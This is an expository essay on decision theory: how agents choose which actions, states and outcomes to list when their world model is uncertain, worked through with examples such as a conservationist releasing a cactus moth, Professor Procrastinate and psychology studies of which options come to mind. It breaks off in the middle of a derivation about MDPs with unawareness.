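# Which actions and outcomes to consider when predicting consequences with an uncertain model

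## The decision problem and the lists it depends on

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, firm, government or machine) should choose when it does not know what will follow from its choice. In the standard method, the agent first lists what it could do, what it is unsure of and what might result, then scores the options and takes the best. Theorists have written mostly about the scoring. Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, an introduction for university students, contrasts this focus with field research by Henry Mintzberg and his colleagues, who found that developing options dominated 21 of the 25 decision processes they studied.

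To set out a decision problem, an agent lists the possible actions and their outcomes. These lists come from its world model, which is whatever it uses to predict the results of an action, such as a belief, a set of equations or a trained network. If the model is wrong or incomplete, the lists will be too, and scoring the listed options carefully cannot correct them.

### The decision table

A decision table has a row for each option and a column for each state. An option is something the agent can do, as described in the comparison, and the choice of description matters. A state is a way the world might be that the agent's choice does not determine. Each cell holds the outcome of one option in one state.

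Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical book about reasoning with an incomplete view of the possibilities, describes a conservationist who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. An invasive cactus, the prickly pear, is spreading. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep uprooting it by hand. The outcomes below are close to the book's, but the probabilities and utilities (numbers for how much she values each outcome) are invented for the arithmetic.

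| | Moth eats the pear if released (probability 0.7) | Moth does not eat the pear if released (probability 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Pear eradicated: 100 | Pear thriving, resources wasted: −10 |
| Uproot by hand | Pear thriving, uprooting goes on: 20 | Pear thriving, uprooting goes on: 20 |

The expected utility of an option is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

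EU(option) = sum over the states of (probability of the state) × (utility of the option's outcome in that state)

EU(release) = 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−10) = 67

EU(uproot) = 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 20 = 20

Release has the highest score by a wide margin. If *p* is the probability that the moth works, release scores 110*p* − 10, which exceeds 20 whenever *p* is above about 0.27. She could be badly wrong about the moth's appetite and release would still score highest.

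The column "the moth eats the pear if released" states a fact about the moth, so its probability is the same whichever option she picks. If she had labelled the columns "the pear dies out" and "the pear survives", her choice would have changed the probabilities, and each row would have needed its own pair of figures. Decision theorists normally want the rows to be options that exclude one another. Hansson gives the example of a man torn between a morning lecture and an evening concert until a friend asks why he does not go to both. He had three options, or four if he could also stay at home. The conservationist might likewise release the moth and keep some of her workers uprooting.

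Her table also omits two actions that Steele and Stefánsson mention, a targeted chemical control and a different biological one, either of which might have served her ends at less risk to the ecosystem. They also mention a state she never considered, in which the moth itself becomes a pest and eats native plants. Their example is based on events in Australia in the 1920s, where the moth did eradicate the cactus, though other introductions of this kind there ended badly. We can learn little about the table from the good result, because someone who had overlooked the danger to native plants would have released the moth just as confidently if the danger had been real.

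### Kinds of uncertainty

The conservationist can be uncertain in at least four ways, and expected utility handles some of them much better than others.

Even if 0.7 is exactly right, the moth may fail. The weights in the formula account for this chance within the model.

She may also doubt a parameter, here the 0.7. Suppose she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The average is still 0.7 and release still scores 67, so the doubt doesn't affect a single irrevocable choice. It does affect the value of a small trial, because she could use the trial to learn which figure is right. The classical theory does not distinguish this doubt from chance. *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that one "state space" covers both unknown fixed quantities and truly random events.

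Doubt about structure concerns which variables belong in the model and how they connect. Steele and Stefánsson's conservationist wonders about drought, not because she cares about it for its own sake, but because it may affect whether the moth thrives. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that drought has probability 0.4, and that the moth succeeds with probability 0.4 in a drought and 0.9 otherwise. The overall probability of success is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.7, as before. But if a drought has already begun, the probability is 0.4, and the value of release drops to 34. Refining her overall estimate would not have shown her that the moth's chances depend on drought.

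An agent is unaware of a possibility if it cannot take that possibility into account, either because it has not thought of it or because its model cannot express it. Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Unawareness in this sense includes absent-mindedness as well as missing concepts. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, with imported coal as the apparent alternative, the decision-makers did not consider the climate. Their decision was arguably right, but they lacked one of the best reasons for it.

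Textbooks often grade uncertainty on a single scale. Hansson's version runs from certainty through risk (known probabilities) and uncertainty (partly known probabilities) to ignorance (no known probabilities). The scale measures how much an agent knows about the probabilities of the states on its list. An agent can have an excellent estimate for every one of them while the state that occurs is missing from the list. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, therefore treats an incomplete list of states as a separate kind of uncertainty. She also distinguishes the case where an agent cannot tell which outcome an option would have in a given state.

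A classical answer to that last case comes from the American statistician Leonard J. Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave expected utility its best-known axioms. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, Savage advises splitting the state "rotten" into two states, "rotten, and a rotten egg spoils the omelette" and "rotten, and it does not." Doubt about the model then becomes ordinary doubt about which state is the true one. This works for any possibility the cook can put into words but not for those he hasn't thought of, so some theorists add a catch-all entry for everything not listed.

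### Small worlds

Savage did not think that his theory applied everywhere. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", and built his theory on the first. Following it literally would mean making a complete plan, with a response ready for every contingency. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, his son Sam Savage (2020) quotes his father's admission that planning even a picnic or a game of chess this way is "utterly beyond our power". The elder Savage therefore confined the theory to "small worlds", simplified problems in which each state combines many finer ones. For example, a world with only the states "rainy" and "sunny" is smaller than one with the four combinations of rain or sun and wind or calm. The "grand world" includes every distinction.

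Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, takes the restriction to small worlds seriously, noting that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside one. He argues that the axioms require only that judgements be consistent with one another. An agent makes them consistent by imagining each piece of news she might receive, asking what she would then believe, and revising her gut feelings until everything fits. She can finish this process in a small world but not in a large one. When an event occurs whose implications she never worked through, it would be foolish of her not to think again.

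In practice everyone uses small tables, so a good deal hangs on whether a small table ranks the options as a finer one would. For expected utility there is an exact condition. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, state it: the utility of each coarse outcome must equal the probability-weighted average of the finer outcomes inside it. The condition is easy to break without noticing. *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (2013) has the example of an outdoor party, where "rain" can be split into "drizzle" and "downpour". With invented numbers, let sun have probability 0.6 and rain 0.4, and let a party indoors be worth 50 in any weather. Outdoors is worth 100 in sun. The host pictures rain as drizzle and gives a wet party 30:

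- With one column for rain, outdoors scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 = 72, and the host stays outdoors.
- With drizzle (0.2, worth 30) and downpour (0.2, worth −100) in separate columns, outdoors scores 60 + 6 − 20 = 46, and the party moves inside.

The correct coarse value for a wet party was −35, the average of 30 and −100. But the host could hardly have known that without thinking about downpours, a refinement that the coarse table was supposed to make unnecessary.

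The problem is worse for agents who weigh risk differently. The philosopher Lara Buchak's rival to expected utility lets a cautious agent give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case. Thoma and Weisberg consider a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2, which is worth 5/9 on one version of Buchak's rule. If the two lower outcomes are merged and the merged outcome is valued by the same rule, the gamble is worth 4/9. Changing how outcomes are described can also change which option ranks higher. A sure million dollars beats a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing, by 1 to 0.9901, if the million is treated as a final outcome. When Thoma and Weisberg allow for everything else that might still go well or badly in the winner's life, the gamble wins by 0.900 to 0.887. These figures depend on how much spread they assume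 in those later outcomes, and with half that spread a slightly more cautious agent can have the usual preferences.

A coarse table can also give the wrong probabilities. We can find the cook's probability that the egg is good by adding up the finer states, say 1/6 for "good and fresh" and 1/6 for "good and stale", which makes 1/3, or we can infer it from his choices in the coarse table. As Drechsler explains, Savage knew that the two could disagree, and he called a small world adequate only if its probabilities matched those of the grand world. We can't check whether they match, because nobody has a grand world to compare with.

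On Savage's ideal view, the numbers in a table already reflect whatever it leaves implicit, so making those considerations explicit cannot change the choice. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) rejects this, calling it "a fact of life" that further considerations can change the choice, and proposes enlarging the table as deliberation goes on. The drawback is that an agent may commit itself to something it would have rejected after more thought. Shafer's *Savage Revisited* (1986) goes further. It treats a small world as something the analyst constructs, and the whole calculation as an argument by analogy with a gambler in a game of pure chance, which may or may not be convincing in a given case. The party example favours these critics, but tables are still useful, since adding a column to the first table showed what was wrong with it.

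### Why the lists must be cut

Adding columns and rows can quickly make the table too large to evaluate. An agent with ten possible actions at each of ten steps has ten billion sequences to compare. A computer that scored a million sequences a second would need just under three hours. With twenty steps, it would need about three million years. These figures assume that each action has one certain result. If every action could turn out in two ways, the ten-step problem would contain roughly ten trillion different courses of events.

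The number of states grows in a similar way. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (2013) gives a count of up to *r*ᵃ states for *a* options and *r* possible results, because each state specifies the result of every option. A smoker who can continue or quit, and who may or may not get cancer, faces four possible states. Ten options with three possible results each would allow 59,049.

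How much cutting is necessary depends on who is deciding. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) defines a small world by the ratio of the number of possible states to a measure of the agent's cognitive ability, so the same problem can be small for one agent and big for another. Savage defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out no relevant aspect. This definition is little help in choosing what to drop because, as *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) objects, it does not settle which aspects are relevant.

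An agent that cuts options or states from its lists can go wrong in two opposite directions, one of which is to leave out a plausible alternative. If the conservationist leaves out an option, she misses out on whatever it would have gained over the best one on her list. If she leaves out a state, she puts the wrong value on options she has listed, as she does with her 67 for release.

Or it can give a remote possibility too much weight. Suppose someone suggests to her that the moth might carry a blight that destroys the country's harvests, and puts the chance at one in a million and the loss at 100 million on her scale. The product is −100, which lowers release from 67 to about −33, below uprooting, even though nobody has any grounds for the estimated chance or loss. A story about a catastrophe caused by uprooting, with equally baseless numbers, would reverse the ranking again.

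Avoiding one error does not prevent the other. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) gives the example of a planner who has to get a party of missionaries across a river, and who might prepare for a snapped oar or a sudden violent thunderstorm. Then the boat springs a leak and sinks. The decision analyst's defence is that a leak was outside the model, and only marginally more relevant than many other things that it seemed natural to leave out. This defence depends entirely on how the analyst chose what to leave out, and leaks are an ordinary hazard for boats.

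## Describing the options

The wording of a row can change its score. The conservationist wrote "release the moth", and the row scored 67. If she had written "eradicate the pear with the moth", both cells in that row would have read "pear eradicated" and the row would have scored 100, even though she would have been releasing the same moths.

The expected utility formula assigns a score to any description, including descriptions of things the agent cannot choose. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden, 2012) gives the example of the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. It has a very high expected utility, but nobody can choose it now. An agent therefore needs a way to tell which descriptions belong on its list of options.

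### Functions and propositions

Savage treated an option as a function that assigns one outcome to each state, so "release the moth" is the pair of entries in its row. In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey instead treated an option as a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "I release the moth". Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions in Jeffrey's version, so an agent can ask how probable an outcome is given an act. Schwarz (2020) adopts this version in *Objects of Choice*, partly because it allows that question.

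Mullen (2018) observes in *Options for Decision Theory* that both theories mostly leave open which functions or propositions are options. Savage's theory covers every function from states to outcomes, including one that gives "pear eradicated" in every state, but nothing the conservationist can do corresponds to that function.

Schwarz starts from what an agent can do. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will reach the ground whatever she wants, but a hiker at a junction will go left or right depending on what she believes and wants. An agent can do something, in the sense that matters here, if some decision open to her would bring it about. He then proposes three conditions:

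- Ability: a proposition is an option only if the agent can make it true. Otherwise "lift off into the sky" might come top of the hiker's list, and we would have to call her irrational for staying on the ground.
- Cover: for anything the agent can make true, the list contains an option that would make it true if she chose it. At a junction, a list with only "turn left" fails. So does the first list of Hansson's man, which left out going to both the lecture and the concert.
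- Maximality: a proposition is an option only if no other option entails it. If "raise the left hand" and "raise the right hand" are on the list, "raise a hand" comes off.

Schwarz admits he has no proof of these conditions and relies on their intuitive appeal. The conditions also allow some bad descriptions, because an agent is sometimes able to do something without knowing that it can.

### The berry case

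Suppose you find a shrub on a Sunday and consider eating one of its berries. They are blueberries, but you suspect that they are tutsan berries, which are poisonous. If you eat one, you eat a berry, you eat a blueberry, and you eat a berry on a Sunday. Schwarz counts these as three descriptions of one act.

The berries are in fact blueberries, so you can make "I eat a blueberry" true, and the description meets Ability. Suppose the probability that they are tutsan is 0.6, and that eating a blueberry is worth 10, poisoning −100 and walking on 0 (the numbers are invented).

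EU(eat a berry from the shrub) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−100) = −56

EU(eat a blueberry) = 1 × 10 + 0 × (−100) = 10

If the list of options includes "eat a blueberry", that option scores higher than walking on, so you eat a berry that you think is probably poisonous. The arithmetic is correct, since a person who eats a blueberry does not get tutsan poisoning. But the option's description assumes that the berry is a blueberry, which is what you were unsure about, so the calculation leaves out the risk of poisoning. This happens whether the probabilities are conditional on the act or reflect only what the act would cause.

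A description can also include too little detail. "Eat something" doesn't specify whether you eat a berry or the cracker in your bag. Its score is an average of the scores for those two options, weighted by how likely you think you are to do each, so it doesn't help you choose between them.

### Certainty against detail

An obvious repair is to allow only descriptions that the agent is sure of. Schwarz considers two versions. Under Modal Certainty, you must be certain that you can make the proposition true. This rules out "eat a blueberry" at the shrub. But suppose you have two berries and know that one is a blueberry and the other a tutsan berry, but not which is which. Modal Certainty allows "eat the blueberry" here, because you are certain that one of your choices would do it. Deliberational Certainty is stricter and requires that you could become certain of the proposition merely by making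 a decision. It rules out "eat the blueberry", because no decision could make you certain that you were eating the blueberry.

Taken literally, the stricter rule excludes nearly every action. You can't be certain that you can raise your arms, because your muscles may have stopped working. If you list "raise my arms" anyway, your not being paralysed counts in its favour, since nobody who is paralysed raises their arms. Someone who fears paralysis would then have a reason to raise their arms, which is absurd.

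An agent can be surer of performing an act if it is described vaguely, but vague descriptions conflict with Cover because they can fail to distinguish the act from everything else she could do. Jeffrey imagined an experienced marksman aiming at a distant target, who adjusts his posture and his rifle to the wind. He can hold the rifle in thousands of slightly different ways, and he controls which one he adopts. He can be fairly sure that he will shoot at the target, but "shoot at the target" does not distinguish between these ways. A description that did would have to give exact angles, which he doesn't know.

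### Abilities, decisions and labels

The simplest account lists whatever the agent can in fact do. Hedden tests it on Jane, a hiker who reaches a raging creek. She can ford it, and fording has the highest score of anything she can do. But the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she would get across. She would be foolish to rely on the score for "ford the creek", because it leaves out the possibility that she tries and fails, in which case she has not forded it. Jane has a twin with the same beliefs and desires who cannot ford her own creek. The twins would have different lists, and neither could tell which was hers. Listing what Jane *believes* she can do would not help, because she might be wrong, and then the option with the highest score could be impossible.

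Hedden would list only decisions as options. Jane can decide to ford the creek and then fail, so the score for that decision now takes the danger into account. He requires that an option be something the agent can do, that she believe she can do it, and that anyone with the same beliefs and desires have the same option. Decisions seem to meet these requirements, since what people can decide appears to depend only on their own minds.

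His account also handles cases in which the decision itself has bad consequences. Suppose you would like to skip church tomorrow, and you believe that God punishes people who decide to stay away but not people who forget or sleep through the alarm. "Stay home" may score well if you think you would most likely do it by oversleeping, but you cannot choose to oversleep by accident, and "decide to stay home" scores badly.

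The main objection is that outside forces can interfere with decisions too. A demon might monitor your brain and strike you down if you are about to decide to turn left. You then can't make that decision, though someone with the same beliefs and desires and no demon can. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality do not apply to a person under this kind of interference. *Options must be external* (2020) argues that because such cases are always possible, his requirements leave every agent with no options at any time. It keeps the requirement that an agent be able to take each of her options, but drops the requirement that her options depend only on her mind. The marksman case is a bigger problem in practice, because his decision to shoot at the target leaves open thousands of ways of holding the rifle.

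Schwarz keeps decisions as options but stops describing them. His model is a robot with a set of motor commands, each of which has a label in the robot's probability function. The label describes nothing, and the robot learns from experience what tends to follow each command. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a glass wall blocks the way with probability 0.1 and that the floor is slippery with probability 0.2. If there is no wall, command L always moves the robot left on a dry floor and does so half the time on a slippery one. The probability that L moves it left is

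0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.81

If the robot learns that the floor is slippery, the figure drops to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This changes the prediction for L but not the option itself.

Labels remove the conflict between certainty and detail, because they don't describe the outside world and no two are the same. Schwarz thinks that human choices work in a similar way, with internal control states in place of motor commands, and he calls the labels "virtual" options. But he too has to make an exception for the demon, so he restricts decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions. He concedes that he may also have to exclude agents who merely suspect that they lack such control. That could exclude many cases, since people often doubt whether they have the willpower to decide on something difficult.

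The options in a decision table can have meaningful descriptions. Schwarz says that "eat a berry from the shrub" is usually good enough, because how exactly you pick the berry hardly matters and adding far-fetched states such as sudden paralysis would not change the result. Where failure is a serious possibility, he suggests describing the option as "decide to eat a berry" instead.

### Options that take time

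Many options take days or years to carry out, and an agent who considers one has to allow for her own later conduct. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, whom a graduate student has asked to review a paper before a job talk. The philosopher Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) devised the case in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, made it central to their argument. The professor could do one of three things (the values are invented):

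- accept and write the review, so that the student gets a first-rate job offer: 100
- decline, so that the student gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer: 60
- accept and not write the review, so that the student gets no offer: 0

She is able to write the review. But if she accepts, she will put it off and never write it.

Actualists hold that she should decline, because they judge an act by what would actually happen if she performed it. Possibilists hold that she should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action she could follow over her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains that the two sides can agree about everything she is able to do and still disagree about which of those acts are relevant options.

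Actualists point out that if she accepts, as possibilists think she should, the student ends up with nothing. In some versions of the case, the student's life is at stake. Actualists also say that a friend who knew her habits would tell her to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman answers that the best advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what you tell him, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, you should tell him to turn left. Possibilists also distinguish two kinds of obligation. The professor's unconditional obligation is to accept and write, but given that she won't write, she has a conditional obligation to decline. Possibilists thereby grant most of what she needs to know, since she has to answer the student today and knows her own habits.

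The best argument for possibilism is that actualism excuses people too easily. It implies that the professor has no obligation to help, because she is unreliable. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills someone today, though he could kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today. But possibilism can also excuse people too easily. Apathetic Andy could spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. He could give his spare money to charity tomorrow either way, but he will give only if he reads Singer. Possibilism permits the video games, because he *could* still give afterwards.

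Jackson and Pargetter are actualists who think that what the professor ought to do depends on which options she compares. She ought to decline if she compares accepting with declining, but she ought to accept and write if she compares whole courses of action. She can't do both, but they argue that she can still do everything she ought. If she did accept and write, it would no longer be true that she would fail to write if she accepted, so the reason for declining would disappear. They have to give up the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

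Their method gives strange results when the list has the form "do it or don't". Suppose a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and that if he didn't gamble he would kill. If the only options listed are gambling and not gambling, the method implies that he ought to gamble, although he could go to work, which is better than gambling or killing. They can reply that he ought to go to work when all three options are listed. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) suggests that the remaining disagreement is about what the English question "Ought I to do this or not?" means. Someone deciding what to do should plainly use the full list.

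On securitism, a middle position, an agent's options are only the courses of action that she can secure by what she intends now. Suppose one professor would fail to write the review whatever she resolved today. "Accept and write" is not one of her options, so she should decline. Another professor would accept only in order to let the student down, but if she resolved now to accept and write, she would do it. Accepting and writing is therefore an option for her, and it is her best one. Simple actualism, applied to "accept" and "decline", implies that both should decline. Critics say that securitism still excuses people for their bad dispositions, which matters if the question is whom to blame. Hedden treats the first professor's decisions as her options and also concludes that she should decline. He would direct any criticism at her weak will, or at her belief that she will procrastinate if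 she has no good evidence for that belief.

An actualist can list the acts open to the agent now and predict her later conduct like any other consequence. A possibilist lists whole plans, evaluates each as if the agent will carry it out, and recommends the first step of the best one. A securitist also lists whole plans, but excludes any that the agent would not carry out even if she decided to today.

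In practice people are unsure what they will do later. The debate usually assumes that there is a fact about what the professor would freely do, and *Probabilism* (2023) objects that this conflicts with the idea that freedom requires an open future. The professor can at least estimate a probability *q* that she will write the review if she accepts. Accepting then scores 100*q* and declining scores 60, so she should accept if *q* is above 0.6. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) draws attention to what she calls the happy cases, where people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. In those cases *q* is close to 1, and actualists and possibilists agree.

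If *q* is 0.3, accepting scores only 30. But suppose the professor could accept and also arrange a meeting to go through her comments with the student, which would raise *q* to 0.8 but take 5 points off the score. This option scores 80 − 5 = 75, higher than both of the others. She would have missed it if she had considered only whether to accept or decline.

### Writing the list

An agent can guard against most of these mistakes while drawing up the list:

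- Name the step the agent takes, and leave its success to the states. Be suspicious of a row called "win the appeal" or "persuade the board", and of a row with the same outcome in every column. To test a row, put "try to" in front of it and score it again. If the score falls, the original wording was hiding a risk.
- Split a row if two ways of carrying it out could rank differently. "Release the moth" covers a release on one isolated farm and a release across the whole country, and these would have very different results if the moth became a pest.
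- Replace "don't do it" with the particular things the agent could do instead.
- For a plan, ask whether a decision today would secure the later steps. If it wouldn't, list the first step and give the later ones a probability, including any that other people have to take. Then look for a version with a commitment built in, such as a deadline or a deposit.
- Hold every plan to the same standard. It is a bad sign if the agent assumes perfect follow-through for the plan she likes and realistic follow-through for its rivals.

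The conservationist's second row, "uproot by hand", has the same outcome in both columns. She scored it at 20 on the assumption that people would keep doing the work for years, but they may give up or run out of money. If there is an even chance that they will stop, and stopping is worth −10 because the pear thrives and the effort is wasted, the row is worth 5. Release already scored higher, so the correction doesn't change her choice, but it would have if release had scored 10.

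## Finding candidate actions and knowing when to stop

The conservationist could have worded both her rows perfectly and still not thought of the chemical control. Candidate actions are the options an agent has thought of and is evaluating, and they are usually a tiny fraction of what it could do. Someone deciding what to cook tonight could make thousands of dishes but will probably consider two to four.

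Considering more options improves the choice but takes time. *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) simulates this trade-off with an agent that has 1,000 possible actions, whose values change with the circumstances. Looking up an action's average past value takes no time, working out its value in the present case takes one unit of time, and performing it takes 25. In 1,025 units, an agent that evaluates every action can perform the best one once, while an agent that relies only on past averages can act 41 times but will often choose worse actions.

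The agents that earned the most picked a few actions with good records and evaluated only those. The best number to evaluate was between 2 and 12, depending on how closely an action's past value matched its present value. An agent that evaluates 12 candidates each time can act only 27 times, so its choices have to be considerably better to make up for losing a third of its actions. Evaluating a few actions picked at random did much worse. When there were only 20 possible actions and each took a long time to perform, evaluating all of them was nearly as good as the best method. The simulation does not cover choices people make once in a lifetime, such as where to go to college. The conservationist's choice is closer to those, and she has time to consider more than a dozen options.

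### What comes to mind

Morris and colleagues think people search this way too. On their account, people store a rough value for each action, averaged over past occasions, and the actions with high stored values come to mind first. People then work out which of these suits the present case. Some AI planners work similarly, with a trained network suggesting a few moves for the planner to evaluate. The evidence for the account comes from nine experiments, with 3,972 US residents in the final analyses.

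In the first experiment, the researchers asked 185 people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed much chewing, so their usual favourites might be unsuitable. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had quickly rejected, and rated how much they liked each one in general and how good it would be that night.

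Of the foods that came to mind, 66% were above the midpoint of the scale for general liking and 13% were below it. For suitability that night, 49% were above the midpoint and 33% were below. People mostly rejected the unsuitable foods, as 85% of the dinners they chose were above the midpoint for suitability and only 3% were below. General liking predicted whether a food came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.16).

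The gap was similar when 90 people chose a meal for a friend with comparable restrictions (0.57 and 0.17). In a third experiment, 105 people also rated how often they ate each food, and liking (0.34) predicted what came to mind better than frequency (0.12) or suitability (0.10). This suggests that people don't simply think of what they eat most often.

Nobody knows which foods these people could have thought of but didn't, so the researchers had to make assumptions to estimate the probabilities. They avoided this problem in later experiments by using the months of the year. Each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, and participants learned the values by choosing between pairs of months 132 times. The researchers then asked participants for a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and stressed that the old points were irrelevant to the new task.

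Months with high points still came to mind more often, but the effect was small. Among 324 people, the fitted odds that a month came to mind were about 1.4 times as high for a month worth 12 points as for one worth 1. In a preregistered replication with 373 people, they were about 1.3 times as high. Once a month had come to mind, its old points had no detectable effect on whether people chose it. In a third version with 326 people, points again affected which months came to mind, but the researchers found no effect of how often people had chosen a month during training.

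Large numbers might just be easier to remember. To test this, the researchers gave half of another 1,787 people months that each lost them 1 to 12 points. If only the size of the number mattered, the months with the biggest losses should have come to mind most. They didn't, but the months with the smallest losses weren't detectably more likely to come to mind either. So the evidence that value affects what comes to mind is mainly from gains.

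The last two experiments asked some people for the worst option instead of the best. In one, with 387 people, those trying to name the dinner they would *least* want were over six times as likely to think of a food they liked as those trying to name their favourite were to think of one they disliked. This gap could be partly because people know more dishes they like than dishes they dislike. The other experiment ruled out that explanation by asking 395 people about months, since people know all twelve, and found a smaller difference in the same direction. However, the researchers collected the data in two batches and the difference was statistically significant in only one, so they call the result preliminary.

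All nine experiments rely on people's memory of what they had just considered. The researchers chose this method because asking people to think aloud might have changed what they thought of.

### Options that people treat as impossible

In *The psychological representation of modality*, Phillips and Knobe imagine a traveller whose car breaks down on the way to the airport. She might consider hailing a taxi or calling a friend, but she normally wouldn't consider stealing a car, persuading the airport to delay the flight, or levitating. Stealing a car is wrong, persuading the airport is unlikely to work and levitating is physically impossible, but they argue that she leaves out all three in the same way, as if none were a real possibility.

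*Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) tested a related claim by asking people what characters in stories like this one could do. All participants judged the same 144 actions, but half had 1.5 seconds to answer and the other half had as long as they wanted. People with time to reflect rarely said that immoral acts, or irrational ones such as selling the car for a ride to the airport, were impossible. People in a hurry said so almost 40% of the time (Phillips, *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, TheScienceBreaker). The effect was smaller for irrational acts than for immoral ones, according to the researchers' account on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2017). *The moral landscape of war* (Watkins and Brandt, 2019) replicated the effect for immoral acts.

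Time pressure made no real difference to judgements about ordinary acts such as taking a taxi, so carelessness is not a good explanation. Another possible explanation is that immoral acts just seem unlikely. Phillips and Knobe reply with evidence from young children, who were more likely to say that magic would be needed for a boy to lie to his father to get out of school than for the father to take him to a park all day instead, even though adults thought the lie was much more likely. This is evidence against the explanation in children's case, but adults in a hurry might reason differently.

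Adults may also fail to distinguish between different questions when they answer quickly. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* describes a follow-up in which 584 people judged 240 actions. Each person answered one of five questions, such as whether an action was morally acceptable or whether someone should do it. For immoral actions, the average correlation between the answers to different questions was 0.83 when people answered quickly and 0.23 when they took their time. People who had to answer quickly seem to have used one rough standard for all five questions, and they may answer "is it possible?" in a similar way.

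The experimenters in these studies supplied every action, so the results are only indirect evidence about which actions people leave out when they have to think of their own. The results do fit a review by Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), *How we know what not to think*, which concludes that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable.

### When the shortcut fails

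Considering only what has usually worked saves a lot of time if the present case resembles past ones. It works badly in unusual cases, as with the dental patients, and doesn't help with actions the agent has never tried or seen. It also makes bad options harder to find when someone needs them. A manager looking for projects to cut may keep thinking of the successful ones. A shopkeeper planning against theft has to consider what a thief would do, including things she would never do herself.

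More time helps with the last problem, since people who reflected seldom called immoral acts impossible. For unusual cases, it may help to search memory for options that meet the case's requirements. Morris and colleagues suggest that people did some of this in the food experiments, perhaps by trying to recall dishes that were crisp or dry. The conservationist could ask what kills a cactus instead of what she has used on other weeds. Memory doesn't always allow this kind of search. For example, few people can recall months by their third letter, but people could have gone through all twelve in a few seconds and found the best answer, May.

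### Searching for unknown actions

An agent has no reason to search for new actions unless it suspects it is missing some. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study an agent that knows there may be actions it is unaware of. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice. In each situation the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to another situation with some probability. The standard model assumes the agent knows every available action, but in their version it knows only some of them and has a special action called "explore". Exploring leaves the agent in the same situation but may reveal a new action. In chess, for example, exploring means thinking, which uses up time on the clock and sometimes produces a good move.

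The discovery probability D(*j*,*t*) is the chance that the *t*-th attempt to explore reveals a new action, given that *j* actions remain to be found and the previous *t* − 1 attempts failed. It never falls as *j* rises, because having more actions to find can't make finding one harder. How it changes with *t* depends on the search. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone has fewer places left to check after each failure, so D rises. If the agent tests possible actions at random, D stays constant. Halpern and colleagues expect D to fall for a mathematician looking for a proof, because she comes to doubt that one exists. But D already assumes that there is something to find, so that doubt belongs in her estimate of *j*. D would fall if she tried her most promising ideas first.

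The agent learns to play near-optimally if, after enough time, its average reward is almost as high as it could have earned by knowing every action from the start, with as small a chance of failure as we like. Whether it can do so depends on the sum D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) and so on, which covers the hardest case, where only one action is left to find:

- If the sum is finite, and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee near-optimal play, however long the agent searches.
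- If the sum grows without limit, the agent can learn to play near-optimally. But if the sum over the first *T* attempts grows only as fast as ln(ln *T*), the time needed is exponential in 1/δ, where δ is the chance of failure that the agent will accept.
- The agent can learn in polynomial time, which means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of quantities such as 1/δ and the number of actions, exactly when the sum over the first *T* attempts is at least *m*₁ ln *T* + *m*₂ for some constants with *m*₁ above zero. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, state the condition in this form.

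The sum matters because the chance that every attempt fails is the product of the terms 1 − D(1,*t*), and this product is at most *e* to the power of minus the sum. If the sum grows without limit, this chance shrinks to zero.

Halpern and colleagues illustrate the hopeless case with an agent that is in the same situation every time and has two actions. It knows one of them. It also knows exactly how much better the other one pays, but not what it is, much as a mathematician may know what a proof would be worth. Let D(1,*t*) = 1/(*t* + 1)², so that the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, and so on. The chance that attempt *t* fails can be split into two factors:

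1 − 1/(*t* + 1)² = *t*/(*t* + 1) × (*t* + 2)/(*t* + 1)

When we multiply these chances together, nearly everything cancels:

(1/2 × 3/2) × (2/3 × 4/3) × … × (*t*/(*t* + 1) × (*t* + 2)/(*t* + 1)) = (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1))

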